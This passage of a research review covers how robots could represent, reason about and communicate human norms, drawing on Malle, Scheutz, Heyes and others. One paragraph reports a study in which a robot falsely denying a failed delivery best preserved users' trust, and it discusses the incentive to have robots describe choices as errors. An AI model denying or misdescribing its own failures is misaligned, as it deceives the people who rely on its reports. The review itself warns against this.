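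The argument doesn't rely on norm strengths, and it gives the robot a reason that it can give to other people. But its last step is doubtful. A bank clerk who cannot reach the manager is excused from getting permission to open the vault, but still may not open it. The medication seems acceptable because the patient is in severe pain and the drug is harmless, which brings back the weighing that the argument was supposed to avoid.

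An experiment by Malle and colleagues from 2015 also fits poorly with simple cost-minimising. Participants read about a runaway train that would kill several people unless someone switched it to a track where it would kill one. Of those asked whether switching was permissible, 65% said yes. Other participants were told what the person had done, and 49% thought it was wrong to switch, but only 15% thought it was wrong not to. If people condemned whichever option had the higher cost, then, given that 65% permitted switching, more people should have objected to doing nothing than to switching. Participants seemed to judge people more strictly for harm they cause than for harm they allow. A designer could give causing harm a higher cost, but the answers would still depend on whether one asked what is permissible or what was wrong.

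People may not think of most norms as matters of degree when they apply them. Malle searched a billion-word collection of American English and found that "bad" appears far more often in graded phrases, such as "how bad", than in categorical ones. For "permissible" and similar words, the two uses were much closer in frequency. He concluded that most norm judgments seem to be categorical, so that an action is either permitted or not. This seems to conflict with his work on degrees of strength from the same year. The two could be compatible if people weigh the strengths of norms to reach a decision and then express it as a yes or no.

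Researchers could test this by asking people how strong two norms are and later asking what they would do when the norms conflict. If people add up how bad each violation would be, the difference in strength should predict their choices, and two weaker norms together should sometimes outweigh a stronger one.

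## Communicating about norms

In *A Social-Conceptual Map of Moral Criticism*, Voiklis, Cusimano and Malle (2014) take the main function of morality to be regulating people's behaviour, and they point out that a purely private state could not do that. Someone in a library may be right to disapprove of a phone call, for example, but if they stay silent, the call goes on. Malle and Scheutz separate moral communication from judgment and decision making for the same reason.

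Communication also lets people regulate the robot. In an example from Voiklis and colleagues, a search-and-rescue robot has to choose between saving a crying baby and a screaming adult. Ideally, it would afterwards explain its choice to its supervisor, who might conclude that the robot's "value system" needs adjusting. Without the explanation, the supervisor would have to guess whether the robot had the wrong priorities or had failed to hear the baby.

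### A vocabulary for norms

One aim of the Navy project, according to Tufts University, was to find the minimal vocabulary that people need to communicate about morality. The vocabulary has three parts, covering norms, violations and responses to violations, and Malle and Scheutz divided each part in two. The words about norms include some for people's qualities. The words about violations cover both the act and the person who did it. The words about responses cover both what other people do, such as forgiving, and what the violator does, such as apologising.

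The researchers wanted to turn these categories into a structured set of keywords that a program could use to recognise violations in text. In one of their test sentences, Paul "got fired", went into the personnel manager's office and shot her. The word "shot" is a strong sign of a serious violation in almost any context. A sentence about Sarah, who faked an injury after a car accident, is harder. Faking an injury is not always wrong, since an actor may do it on stage, so the program has to connect the accident with insurance to recognise the violation. Language models now handle such sentences without a hand-built list, so the three categories are more useful today for describing what people talk about than for designing software.

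Malle and Scheutz also claimed in 2015 that adults need this vocabulary to represent norms as well as to discuss them. If so, a creature without language could not have norms.

The evidence from children is mostly against this stronger claim. Köster and Hepach's 11-month-olds, who could barely speak, seemed to expect people to approve of someone who behaved like everyone else, though this doesn't show that the infants were following a norm themselves. In the experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, children picked up a norm from an adult who performed an action without naming it. This shows that people can learn a particular norm without words, but since the children could already talk, it doesn't show that people with no language could do the same. Neither result is decisive, but both fit Malle and Scheutz's later view that people need the vocabulary mainly for communication.

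People can begin to communicate about norms without words, but exceptions, reasons and excuses are hard to convey without language. People in a reading room can glare at a caller to show that they object, but a glare can't convey that two whispered words would have been fine. Nor can the caller explain by gesturing that a relative is in hospital.

### Twenty-eight ways to criticise

Voiklis and colleagues wanted to know how acts of moral criticism differ. They collected about 40 verbs related to "blame" from a thesaurus, then used dictionaries and a large collection of American English to remove rare and ambiguous ones. The remaining 28 included "chide", "scold", "denounce" and "let someone have it".

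The researchers put each verb into the same sentence, "He [verbed] her for the bad thing she had done", without specifying the bad thing. Each of ten groups of 30 people answered a different question about all the verbs, such as how intense the man's emotion was or how socially acceptable his criticism was. Because each participant judged only one feature, a link between two features could not come from participants' theories about which features go together.

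The researchers then used principal components analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many ratings. Three components explained 78% of the variation. The two main ones were intensity and how far the critic engages with the offender in person. Intense verbs suggest a serious offence and strong emotion, while mild ones suggest acceptable criticism and a likely conversation afterwards. Four groups of verbs stood out:

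| | To the offender's face | In the offender's absence, or in thought |
|---|---|---|
| Intense | lash out, attack, berate | vilify, revile, slander |
| Mild | point the finger, accuse, criticise, blame | disapprove, find fault, object to |

The table leaves out a large group of verbs near the middle that the analysis could not separate. Voiklis and colleagues suspect that these verbs depend on things they did not ask about, such as the critic's status and relationship to the offender. An employee can hardly reprimand a boss, for instance. In every sentence, a man criticised a woman, which may have affected how acceptable the criticism seemed.

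The third component consisted almost entirely of one question, whether the woman was likely to improve her behaviour. People agreed less about this than about anything else. On average, one person's ratings correlated with the group's at only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for social acceptability. The researchers think the question may have been too hard to answer without knowing the offender or the offence. That is plausible, but it leaves a gap, because regulating behaviour was the reason for studying criticism. The map could help a robot avoid berating someone when a mild remark would do, but it doesn't show which kind of criticism changes behaviour.

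### Answering an accusation

Voiklis and Malle note in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation* that communities expect blame to be fair and based on evidence. The accused can therefore reply by trying to show that the blamer has the facts wrong.

The right reply depends on whether the act was intentional. Malle and Scheutz use the example of Sharon, who took a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75% of people assume she did it intentionally. If she was homeless and needed a shirt, her need was her reason, which confirms that she took it intentionally but may partly justify the act. If she forgot to take it off before leaving the fitting room, her forgetting caused the act and may excuse her. An excuse also raises the question of what she could and should have done differently, such as checking what she was wearing before she left.

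A reason for an action does not always justify it. Paul shot the manager because he had been fired, but nobody would accept that as a justification. Malle and Scheutz suggest that people might accept the shooting if the manager had been holding two hostages. A justification has to appeal to something that the listener also considers more important than the broken norm, so a robot needs to know the community's norms before it can justify its actions.

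The psychological support comes mainly from Malle's research on how people explain behaviour and assign blame. People quickly revise their blame when they learn something new, so the right kind of reply to an accusation can probably reduce it. There is less evidence that accused people usually choose that kind of reply, and a guilty person has a motive to present a deliberate act as an accident.

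Malle and Scheutz propose that a robot could tell whether it violated a norm intentionally by checking whether it had deviated from its plan. If it had, the violation was unintentional. They class collateral damage, the main case they have in mind, as unintentional. But a robot that foresees harm to bystanders and goes ahead has not deviated from its plan. Joshua Knobe's participants said that people cause harmful side effects like this intentionally. If the robot offered a cause as an excuse, it would probably sound evasive, and people would want to know why it thought the harm was acceptable.

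### Robots that refuse

Scheutz's laboratory tested whether a robot's appearance affects how people respond when it objects to an order. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014), each participant worked with a small robot, either humanoid or not, that protested verbally against a command. The initial results showed no significant difference between the two kinds of robot in how participants behaved or how much agency they thought the robot had. Since these robots had all spoken aloud, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz then tested whether the voice explained the result, in *When Robots Object*. They concluded that the protest has to be in words but need not be spoken. Both results suggest that the content of an objection matters more than the body or voice that delivers it, although a study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect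 one.

*Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) examines how a robot should explain itself when it has moral grounds to refuse an order and would also struggle to carry it out. Mentioning only the physical difficulty could suggest that the robot would obey if it were able to, while mentioning only the norm could suggest that it is capable of the task.

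In the videos, a person tells a small Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto Gabbie, who is asleep. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each of the 97 participants saw three of the nine combinations and chose the best of four refusals for each, which gave 291 choices.

| Reason the robot gives | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 | 45% |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 | 43% |
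| None ("I cannot do that") | 20 | 7% |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 | 4% |

Nearly nine in ten choices included the moral reason. The contents of the cup and the difficulty of the action made no difference. Participants who wanted both reasons often said that a full explanation would help people understand what the robot can do, or would discourage them from asking again. Those who wanted only the moral reason thought the other reason was irrelevant or weakened the point. One wrote that the robot's throwing ability "should not be the decisive factor".

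Hanson and colleagues note that they had already told participants what the robot could do, so the second reason gave them little new information. That reason might be more popular with people who don't know the robot's abilities. Participants also thought every order was fairly wrong, even the one with the empty cup, which they rated 4.7 out of 7. The study therefore provides little evidence about mild or disputed norms. It also measured which refusal observers liked, and a person who wants coffee thrown at someone may react differently.

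Tone matters as well as content. Hanson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people liked a robot less when its politeness did not match the seriousness of the violation. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a similar effect for chatbots that give moral advice. People tended to trust a warm chatbot more when little was at stake, but when a lot was at stake, they attributed more moral agency, and even a greater capacity for emotion, to one with a competent, reasoned tone. This finding complicates Malle and Scheutz's expectation that a robot should show more outrage at worse violations, although advising someone on a hard choice is different from condemning a man who has hit a child.

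### Robots that justify themselves

A robot may have to defend what it has done. Malle and Elizabeth Phillips studied this in 2023 with robots in moral dilemmas, where acting and not acting can both violate a norm. As Hanson and colleagues summarise the results, a robot that justified its decision by a moral principle kept people's trust and received less blame. A correct explanation of what caused the decision did not have these effects. This supports the distinction between reasons and causes, because people who are told how a decision came about still don't know whether it was right.

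*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) compares two explanations that a human or robot partner gave after letting someone down. When the partner said the violation was an error, people recovered their trust in its ability, goodwill and integrity. When the partner said it was a choice, they recovered only their trust in its ability. The results did not differ between human and robot partners.

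Malle and Phillips found that defending a decision preserves trust. This may be compatible with the other finding, despite the apparent conflict, because admitting to a choice is not the same as justifying it. "I decided to leave you waiting" is an admission, while "I left you waiting because another patient had stopped breathing" gives a reason that most people would accept. In a dilemma, listeners also know that every option had a drawback. A useful study would compare an excuse, a bare admission and a justification for the same violation.

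If people forgive errors more easily than choices, a robot's manufacturer has an incentive to make it describe its choices as errors. Falsely denying a failure can preserve trust even better than excusing it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated how people's trust changed after a robot failed to deliver something. People who trusted the robot beforehand had a 0.88 probability of continuing to trust it if it denied the mistake, higher than for any other response. Denial did nothing for people whose trust was already low, and a long explanation was the most likely to win them back. The researchers warn against denials that manipulate the truth. The study covered failures of performance, not violations of moral norms, but its results show why it would be a mistake to train a robot simply to say whatever preserves trust.

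A robot also can't use every justification that a person can. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch examine offers that seem too generous, such as a cookie that comes with two dollars. People who get no good explanation for such an offer tend to imagine hidden risks or bad intentions. In earlier studies, the person or robot making the offer explained that it had eaten cookies with friends, which makes sense only for a person. By the same logic, a robot that excused a mistake by saying it was tired could make matters worse.

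### Robots that change people's norms

If people treat a robot as a member of the community, what it says could affect how strong they think a norm is. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, identified a way a robot could weaken a norm by accident. A robot that receives an ambiguous order usually asks for clarification before considering whether the order is acceptable. If told to punch Sean, it might ask which Sean. The question suggests that the robot is willing to punch one of them, even if its moral reasoning would later stop it.

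DIARC, the architecture that the Navy project built on, had this flaw. Jackson and Williams believed it was the only robot architecture at the time that could both reason morally and ask clarifying questions, but its questions bypassed its moral reasoning.

They tested the effect with 58 people, who watched videos of a humanoid Pepper robot in a laboratory. The participants first rated whether it would be permissible for the robot to knock over one of the computers, on a scale from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7. The average rating was about 2. Half of them then saw a man ask the robot to inspect "the computer", and the robot asked whether he meant the one on the left or the one on the right. The other half saw the same exchange, except that the man asked the robot to knock the computer over. Everyone then answered the questions again.

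People who had seen the second exchange considered knocking over a computer more permissible than before. The change was about one standard deviation greater than in the other group, a large effect. The Bayes factor was about 310, meaning the data were about 310 times more likely if the two exchanges differed in their effect than if they didn't. Participants also became more likely to think that the robot itself saw nothing wrong with the act. Two earlier experiments with written dialogues had produced similar results.

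The statistics are strong, but the cause is less certain. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the man's request may have changed people's minds before the robot said anything. Showing the same request followed by a refusal could separate the effect of the request from that of the robot's response. It is also unclear whether people's *norm* changed. They may have still held the norm against damaging equipment but concluded that it did not apply because these particular computers were broken or unimportant. The experiment measured opinions within minutes of the video, so it doesn't show that anyone would treat a computer differently the next day.

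The flaw is fairly easy to repair. In a later paper, *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams had the robot reason morally about each possible meaning of an order before replying. If every meaning is unacceptable, the robot does not need to ask which one the speaker intended.

Strengthening a norm seems harder than weakening one. Kim and colleagues (2021) gave people a chance to cheat in a dice game after a robot or a human had advised them to be honest. The advice drew on one of three ethical traditions. None of the robot's advice reduced cheating, but advice based on Confucian role ethics did when it came from a human. Jackson and Williams asked for opinions about a computer, whereas Kim and colleagues measured what people did when they could gain by cheating, and behaviour is usually harder to change than stated opinions. General advice given in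 advance may also be weaker than an objection made when someone proposes to do wrong. The two studies therefore don't establish that robots can weaken norms but not strengthen them. Some researchers argue that robots should go further and rebuke people for unethical requests, even if this is impolite.

### The robot as informer

A robot that comments on violations could also make itself unwelcome. Malle and Scheutz expect people to see robots as low in status, and low-status people are not always free to criticise. They therefore want the robot to know the norms for blaming and sometimes to keep quiet, unless safety is at stake. In military, police or rescue teams, it may have to earn its teammates' trust to be allowed to monitor them, or they could reject it as an informer.

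Hanson and colleagues report, encouragingly, that people of different ages and professions think it is important for robots to respond to violations, for the benefit of both violators and bystanders. But these people were judging as observers, and a police officer who agrees in general that robots should speak up may still resent being corrected by the robot in the passenger seat.

Much probably depends on whom the robot tells. In an example from Voiklis and colleagues, a patrol robot mentions a possible violation to its human partner. If the partner is at fault, this is criticism to their face, and they can reply. A report to headquarters is criticism in the partner's absence, the kind described by the verbs on the right of the map by Voiklis and colleagues. It gives the partner no chance to justify the act or correct a misunderstanding first. The calm, private warning that Malle suggests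 would avoid much of the resentment. But it would not be enough for serious violations, where the public has an interest in someone else finding out, and the partner would know that the same robot might one day have to report one.

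## Whether human minds divide norm competence this way

Someone who can apologise for taking a call in a library can usually also keep their voice down there and tell when a whisper will do. The framework nevertheless lists communication, action and reasoning as separate capacities. That division could mean three different things:

- On the task reading, the list names the jobs that any norm follower has to get done, whether it is a person or a machine.
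- On the ability reading, the capacities are separate skills, so a person could have one and lack another.
- On the mechanism reading, the mind has a different mechanism for each capacity.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. Making soup involves chopping vegetables and heating water, but that doesn't mean cooks' brains have a separate mechanism for chopping.

### What the founding papers claim

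The 2019 paper on norm competence mostly supports the task reading. Malle and colleagues present their list as requirements for an artificial agent, and they derive it from properties of norms, such as their varying strength, rather than from evidence of separate parts of the mind. They also write that there is "no solid cognitive or computational model" of how people represent, activate and learn norms, so they can hardly have thought they were describing known mechanisms. The "planning and action modules" they mention belong to the artificial agent.

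Earlier papers come closer to the ability reading, because Malle and Scheutz allowed for partial competence in both robots and children. Neither commits to a separate mechanism for each capacity. Malle warns against looking for one "moral module", but that rules out only a single mechanism for everything.

Malle and colleagues hold that people who comply with a norm must have a mental representation of it. Unlike the rest of the list, this is a claim about how people follow norms as well as what they have to do, and it is more disputed.

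### An innate system for norms

Two philosophers have come closer to claiming that the mind really has separate parts for such tasks. Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, a chapter first published in 2006, propose that people are born with one mechanism for acquiring norms and another for putting them into effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks their model down into seven steps. The acquisition mechanism does the first three and the execution mechanism the rest:

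1. Notice behaviour that suggests a norm exists.
2. Infer what the norm is.
3. Pass it on to the execution mechanism.
4. Store it in a database of norms.
5. Detect when a stored norm applies, and to whom.
6. Produce a motivation to comply.
7. Produce a motivation to punish people who break it.

Suppose a child visiting a library for the first time sees people lower their voices as they come in. The child infers the rule and stores it. On the next visit, the child feels some pressure to whisper and some anger at a man shouting into his phone. Sripada and Stich think people acquire norms automatically and cannot choose to stop, although the mechanism may gradually turn off after adolescence.

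They regard the two mechanisms as innate but think the norms themselves come from the community. This would explain why every known society has norms but their content varies so much. For example, the Semai of Malaysia forbid hitting and even insulting people, whereas the Yanomamö of South America prize displays of bravado in fighting. Children learn the local norms early. In a study of 15 small-scale societies, by the age of nine children already showed much of the variation found in adults' norms of cooperation and fairness.

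Sripada and Stich's most distinctive claim is that people want to comply with norms, and to punish violations, for their own sake. For example, people leave tips in restaurants they will never visit again. For punishment, their main evidence is an experiment in which Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 people play an investment game in groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money and could keep them or invest them in a group project. Every unit invested returned 0.4 units to each of the four players, so the group gained but the investor lost. If everyone invested everything, each player got 32 units, while a single free rider would get 44 (the 20 they kept plus 24 from the other players' investments).

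In one version of the game, players could pay one unit after each round to take three units from someone else. They were anonymous and changed groups every round, so a punisher could not benefit if the free rider behaved better afterwards. Even so, 84.3% of players punished someone at least once in six rounds, and 34.3% did so five times or more.

### How the model compares with the robot framework

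| | Sripada and Stich's model | The robot framework |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | innate, automatic mechanism | learning from instruction, behaviour, its consequences and disapproval |
| Representation | database of norms, in a format still to be discovered | norms with a context, type, strength and prevalence |
| Reasoning | perhaps special processes attached to the database | resolving conflicts by the strength of the norms |
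| Action | built-in motivation to comply | norms that set, confirm or stop goals |
| Communication | no separate part | one of the five capacities |
| Punishment | built-in motivation to punish | sanctions as evidence of a norm's strength |

The two accounts agree most about learning and storage, although Sripada and Stich leave open what form a stored norm takes. They are intrigued by the possibility that people store examples, such as stealing from a church collection plate, instead of rules, and judge a new act by how closely it resembles them. Recent events might bring some examples to mind and not others, so a person could judge the same act differently on different days. If people store norms this way, the notation Malle's group developed could still suit a robot, but it would not describe human memory.

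Sripada and Stich also cite evidence that adults state norms more often than Malle and colleagues suspect. The psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards analysed records of children breaking norms in a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and in a toddler classroom in New York State. The children frequently received explicit instructions, often repeatedly. However, the records concern misbehaviour, when adults are most likely to state a rule.

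The biggest difference is punishment, which is central to Sripada and Stich's model. The robot framework gives it only a marginal role and doesn't require an agent to have any urge to punish. More recent evidence makes this omission look less serious. According to the encyclopedia, people who record their reactions to violations in daily life rarely report confronting the violator. They are more likely to gossip or keep their distance, and when they do confront someone, it is often because they or someone they care about was the victim. Ethnographers have found that third parties rarely punish violators in small-scale societies. In some laboratory studies, bystanders who had the choice preferred rewarding people who followed a norm to punishing those who broke it.

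Gossip can ruin a reputation, so these findings do not show that norms persist without enforcement. But gossip and criticism are also forms of communication. The robot framework includes communication, while Sripada and Stich's model has no separate component for it. Each account therefore covers some of what the other leaves out.

### Heyes's alternative

Heyes agrees that people have a special way of thinking about norms but denies that they are born with it. In her account, children start with general-purpose processes, such as learning from rewards, that they share with many other animals. These processes are implicit, meaning fast, automatic and mostly unconscious. Children later learn from other people how to think explicitly about what is required or forbidden.

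The implicit processes can produce compliance without any stored rule. Heyes gives the example of a Victorian child who stands up whenever an adult enters the room. At first, the child stands because adults respond with smiles and attention. With repetition, standing becomes a habit, and the movement itself starts to feel good because it has often come with rewards. The child then stands for the sake of standing, a kind of motivation that Sripada and Stich thought required a special mechanism.

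Early enforcement can be just as simple. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar, and unexpected events are often unpleasant. A child who sees someone do something unusual may feel uncomfortable and react in an unfriendly way. This reaction discourages the behaviour, even if the child doesn't know that it broke a norm and doesn't intend to change it.

Explicit thinking about norms begins when children represent what other people expect as well as what they do. It becomes more influential in middle childhood and makes possible commentary, Heyes's term for talk about what people ought to do. Heyes classes this explicit thinking as a "cognitive gadget", a mental skill that people build through social interaction and that cultures refine over generations. The standard example is literacy, because people are born without a mechanism for reading but come to read words automatically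 with practice.

### The evidence Heyes contests

Sripada and Stich wrote that it was hard to see how the facts about norms could be explained without innate mechanisms. Heyes accepts most of the facts but thinks they have other explanations:

- Norms may exist everywhere because societies with similar problems found roughly similar solutions.
- Norms matter a great deal, but so does reading, which is too recent an invention to have its own innate mechanism.
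- Children behave normatively at an early age, but this suggests innateness only if their surroundings offer too little information for them to learn it. Adults actually provide plenty. They teach infants to share, and reveal their attitudes in casual remarks.
- People punish strangers at a cost to themselves, but they may have learned to do so in ordinary life, where they often meet the same people again.

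The point about early development is the most important, because if children knew more about norms than they could have learned, innate mechanisms would be the best explanation. Nobody has shown that children have such knowledge of norms in general. But showing that children could learn something from their surroundings doesn't prove that they learned it that way.

Heyes argues that laboratory games exaggerate how willing people are to punish, because the experimenter is always watching. She accepts that people find punishing satisfying. In one experiment, participants paid to punish even when they believed the violator would never find out. But she points out that rats, mice and hamsters will work for a chance to fight, so enjoying aggression isn't specific to humans or to norms.

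Heyes also has evidence that people learn norms much as they learn other things. When someone finds out that other people agree with their opinion of a face or a piece of music, the brain's reward system responds as it does to food or money. These experiments concern shared tastes, not demands, so they are weaker evidence about norms as Malle and colleagues define them. In an experiment closer to that definition, adults learned about a fictional hunting tool called a "stagnar" from examples that gave each one's length and how good it was for hunting. Their idea of a normal stagnar was a blend of the typical length and the ideal one. If people had a mechanism devoted to what *ought* to be so, one would expect it to keep the typical and the ideal more separate.

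Some evidence suggests that people learn to think explicitly about norms from others, but most of it is correlational. Among people aged 5 to 86, scores on Kohlberg's tests of moral reasoning rise with years of formal education. Moral reasoning also develops more in children aged 10 to 15 when their parents ask for their opinions and check that they have understood what the children mean. But schooling could only make people better at explaining their answers, and a thoughtful child may draw parents into better conversations.

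### Replies to Heyes

Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023), who study how children come to understand norms, agree with many of Heyes's criticisms of innate norm systems but think her account makes young children too simple. They favour a middle position, in which children start with a general ability to share goals and attention with other people and build their understanding of norms on that. Two- and three-year-olds protest selectively, taking into account, for example, whether the players agreed on a rule, who owns an object, and whether someone is following a norm or only a personal preference. Many of the experiments showing this controlled for how familiar the actions were, so the children were probably not just reacting to something unusual.

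In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, a reply to her commentators, Heyes (2022) praises this research but objects that it seldom tests the idea of shared goals against a specific rival, so an experiment may confirm a prediction that a simpler theory also makes. In her original article, she had suggested a better test, in which researchers would reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does and then see whom the children correct. If children's protests come from learned rewards and familiarity, they should start to correct a puppet that copies the adult.

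Until somebody runs that test, Schmidt and colleagues have a stronger case against the simplest version of Heyes's account, in which children merely dislike what is unfamiliar, than against general-purpose learning. A child can learn that an action brings smiles in one game and frowns in another, just as an animal can learn that a lever produces food only when a light is on.

Other critics doubt that the explicit processes are special. Heyes reports an objection from the philosopher Kim Sterelny that people may have no distinctive way of thinking about norms, and might reason about permission as they reason about causes. Heyes finds the evidence for special patterns of reasoning about permission and obligation persuasive, but concedes that Sterelny could be right. She says that few specialists would consider the question settled, and that most of the research has tested Western people on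 a single logic puzzle. Sterelny's objection is consistent with the view of Malle's group that moral reasoning is mostly ordinary reasoning applied to norms.

Another objection is that an important gadget would eventually have become an instinct. If every child had to learn the same skill, natural selection should have favoured children who needed less teaching. Heyes replies with research on fear. People notice snakes more readily than flowers, but learned fear of either fades at the same rate when nothing bad follows. Evolution seems to have changed what people pay attention to, but not how they learn. This shows that natural selection need not produce a special mechanism for something important, though it could still have produced one for norms.

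Westra and Andrews doubt there is one answer. They think the mechanisms vary between norms and between people, and that some may lie in the surroundings as well as in the mind. One visitor may be quiet in a library because of a rule they learned at school, another from habit, and a third because thick carpets and silent neighbours make noise feel awkward.

### What these views imply for the five capacities

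None of these accounts supports a separate mechanism for each of the five capacities. Sripada and Stich separate learning from the other capacities, but they tie representation closely to action. In their model, a norm that enters the database automatically brings a motivation to comply with it. The encyclopedia cites research suggesting that people may even need self-control to break a norm they have internalised, such as the norm against breaking promises. In a robot, a stored norm does not automatically bring such a motivation, so the designer has to connect the norm to the robot's goals.

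Sripada and Stich suspect that people keep "two sets of books", with explicit moral beliefs stored outside the norm database. Someone could then change their mind about a moral question after a good argument and still react in the old way the next time it came up. They admit that there is little evidence for this, but if they are right, "representation" covers at least two things in people, the moral beliefs they would state and the norms that drive their reactions.

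Heyes mainly distinguishes implicit from explicit processes. Both can be involved in learning a norm, acting on it and enforcing it, so her division cuts across the framework's list. She also gives communication a larger role. In the framework, communication seems to be something an agent does with norms it already has, but in Heyes's account, children learn to reason explicitly about norms largely by talking with other people. The encyclopedia describes a study that fits this account, in which toddlers who understood more normative language at 18 months enforced norms more at 30 months, although a third factor, such as general mental development, could explain both.

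### Evidence that the capacities come apart

The claim that the parts of norm competence are separate abilities in the human mind requires evidence of people who have one ability but lack another. The best evidence is for a separation between knowing a norm and acting on it.

Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, studied this gap in children aged three to eight. Children of all these ages said that they and other children should share stickers equally with another child, but they did not share equally themselves until they were seven or eight. The researchers concluded that young children know the norm but give it less weight when following it means giving something up. Weak self-control does not seem to explain the gap, because a test of self-control did not account for the change with age, and in a second study three- to six-year-olds correctly predicted that they would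 favour themselves.

Brain damage can produce a more lasting gap. Saver and Damasio (1991) tested a man known as EVR, who had lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. He had been a successful professional, but afterwards he made disastrous decisions about money and relationships. Yet he did as well as healthy people on tests of social knowledge, which included thinking of ways to handle a social problem and reasoning about moral dilemmas.

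The timing of the damage seems to matter. Anderson and colleagues (1999) examined two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Like EVR, they behaved badly, but they also did poorly on tests of social and moral reasoning. One explanation is that the damaged region helps people learn norms and act on them but is not needed to remember them. That would fit the framework's division fairly well. However, the comparison rests on a handful of patients, and children who behave badly from an early age also have different experiences to learn from.

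Experiments on healthy adults avoid some of these problems. Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013) passed a weak electric current through the skull over the right side of the prefrontal cortex while people decided how much money to share. Stimulation that made this region more excitable led people to share more when the other person could punish them, but less when the other person could not, so complying under threat seems to differ from complying voluntarily. The stimulation changed how people acted without changing what they believed the fairness norm required.

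People can also become more likely to comply with a norm without becoming more likely to enforce it. Heyes describes research on people who had experienced institutions that effectively punished selfishness, either in a laboratory game or in their everyday lives. These people gave more in later games, but they were no more likely to punish others for giving too little. This fits poorly with Sripada and Stich's account, in which a norm in the database should motivate both compliance and punishment. They could reply that these people had picked up a habit of giving and never stored a norm, but then they would need a way to tell habits from norms in advance.

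Sripada and Stich cite a drug study that suggests the same thing. Low doses of sulpiride, which blocks some of the brain's dopamine receptors, reduced people's anger and their willingness to punish unfairness. They conclude that emotion drives punishment but find no persuasive evidence that it also drives compliance.

Autism and psychopathy are further examples. Autistic people's difficulties mostly affect their judgments of people rather than events, and psychopaths know norms that they do not care about.

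In most of these findings, people know a norm but do not follow it. That could simply mean that following a norm is harder than knowing it, not that the two rely on separate mechanisms. A tired person may likewise solve an easy crossword but fail at a hard one, using the same abilities for both. Better evidence would come from people who follow norms that they cannot state, which is common in everyday life. Few people could say how much eye contact is appropriate with a boss, though most get it roughly right. But the experiments tested different norms, and this may be one that nobody ever puts into words. A stronger test would compare people on the same norm and find some who can state it but not follow it and others who can follow it but not state it.

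Even that would not show that the mechanisms are separate in the sense that matters for a computer model. In her reply to commentators, Heyes agrees with the neuroscientists Vogel and Lockwood that the brain can use the same learning process in partly different places for social and non-social information. Damage to one place could then impair one ability and spare the other, even though both work in the same way.

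The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the ability reading, in which knowing a norm, following it and enforcing it can vary separately. Reasoning and communication are harder to separate from knowledge, because researchers usually find out what people know by asking them to reason or talk about it. EVR's good scores, for example, reflect all three.

### Which reading the framework needs

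For designing a robot, it is enough to read the framework as a list of tasks. An engineer needs to know what the robot has to do, and can then give each task to a separate program or all of them to one language model. This holds whether Heyes or Sripada and Stich are right about how children learn norms.

The ability reading is useful for testing, and evidence from machines can support it. The language-model agents in *NormGym* did much better when they already knew the local norm than when they had to discover it, so a good score for acting on norms is weak evidence that an agent can learn them. Designers would need to test acting and learning separately even if people who could do one could always do the other.

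A stronger reading is needed only when someone uses the structure of human minds to argue for how a robot should work inside. For example, a designer might claim that a robot with five separate parts will make humanlike mistakes that users can easily predict. This claim would require evidence that people have five such parts, and there is none.

The task reading raises a question about representation, because learning, reasoning, acting and communicating are things a norm follower does, whereas representing a norm is a way of being able to do them. Heyes's Victorian child stands up for adults without needing a stored rule. Malle and colleagues would say that the child has not learned a norm, but their practical reasons for wanting explicit norms concern reasoning and communication more than action. A robot that only had to be quiet in a library could do that without representing the norm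 explicitly.

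## Whether human norms can be carried over to robots

Research on how people hold norms can guide the design of a robot only if the robot should resemble people in this respect. Malle and his colleagues assume that it should. They want a robot in a human community to hold that community's norms in a form like the human one. Their 2019 paper begins with the claims that robots entering human societies must conform to norms, and that the formalisms and algorithms of an agent that acquires human norms must account for how people represent, learn and use them.

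The claim about content is independent of the claim about format. A hospital robot could have the same norms as the nurses but store them in a way that is nothing like a nurse's memory. It could also store its norms much as people do but have different ones, such as a duty to give way to everyone in a corridor.

Malle and colleagues support shared content by arguing that no human community can exist without norms, so it "stands to reason" that communities of humans and machines will not succeed without them either. That is a good reason to give machines some norms, but not necessarily human ones. Surgeons, patients and visitors already follow different norms in the same hospital. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* adds that people who know a community's norms can predict each other much better. But this requires people and robots only to know each other's norms, not to share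 them. Drivers, for example, can predict that an ambulance will go through a red light because they know ambulances follow a different norm.

### A human and a robot in the same dilemma

The project's researchers tested whether people hold robots to the same norms as humans. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues set the runaway train dilemma in a coal mine. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot is inspecting a switch when a train carrying four miners loses its brakes. If the train continues, it will hit a wall and kill all four. If the repairman or robot switches it to a side track, it will kill one miner working there.

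In the first experiment, people said whether switching was permissible. In the second, they learned what the man or the robot had done, then judged whether the action was wrong and how much blame he or it deserved.

| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is permissible | 65% | 74% |
| It was wrong to switch | 49% | 13% |
| It was wrong not to switch | 15% | 30% |
| Average blame for switching (0–100) | 60 | 40 |
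| Average blame for not switching (0–100) | 12 | 29 |

The permissibility figures come from *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021), which reanalysed the answers of 127 people. The other figures come from *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Scheutz and Malle), an early paper that compares them with a newer experiment.

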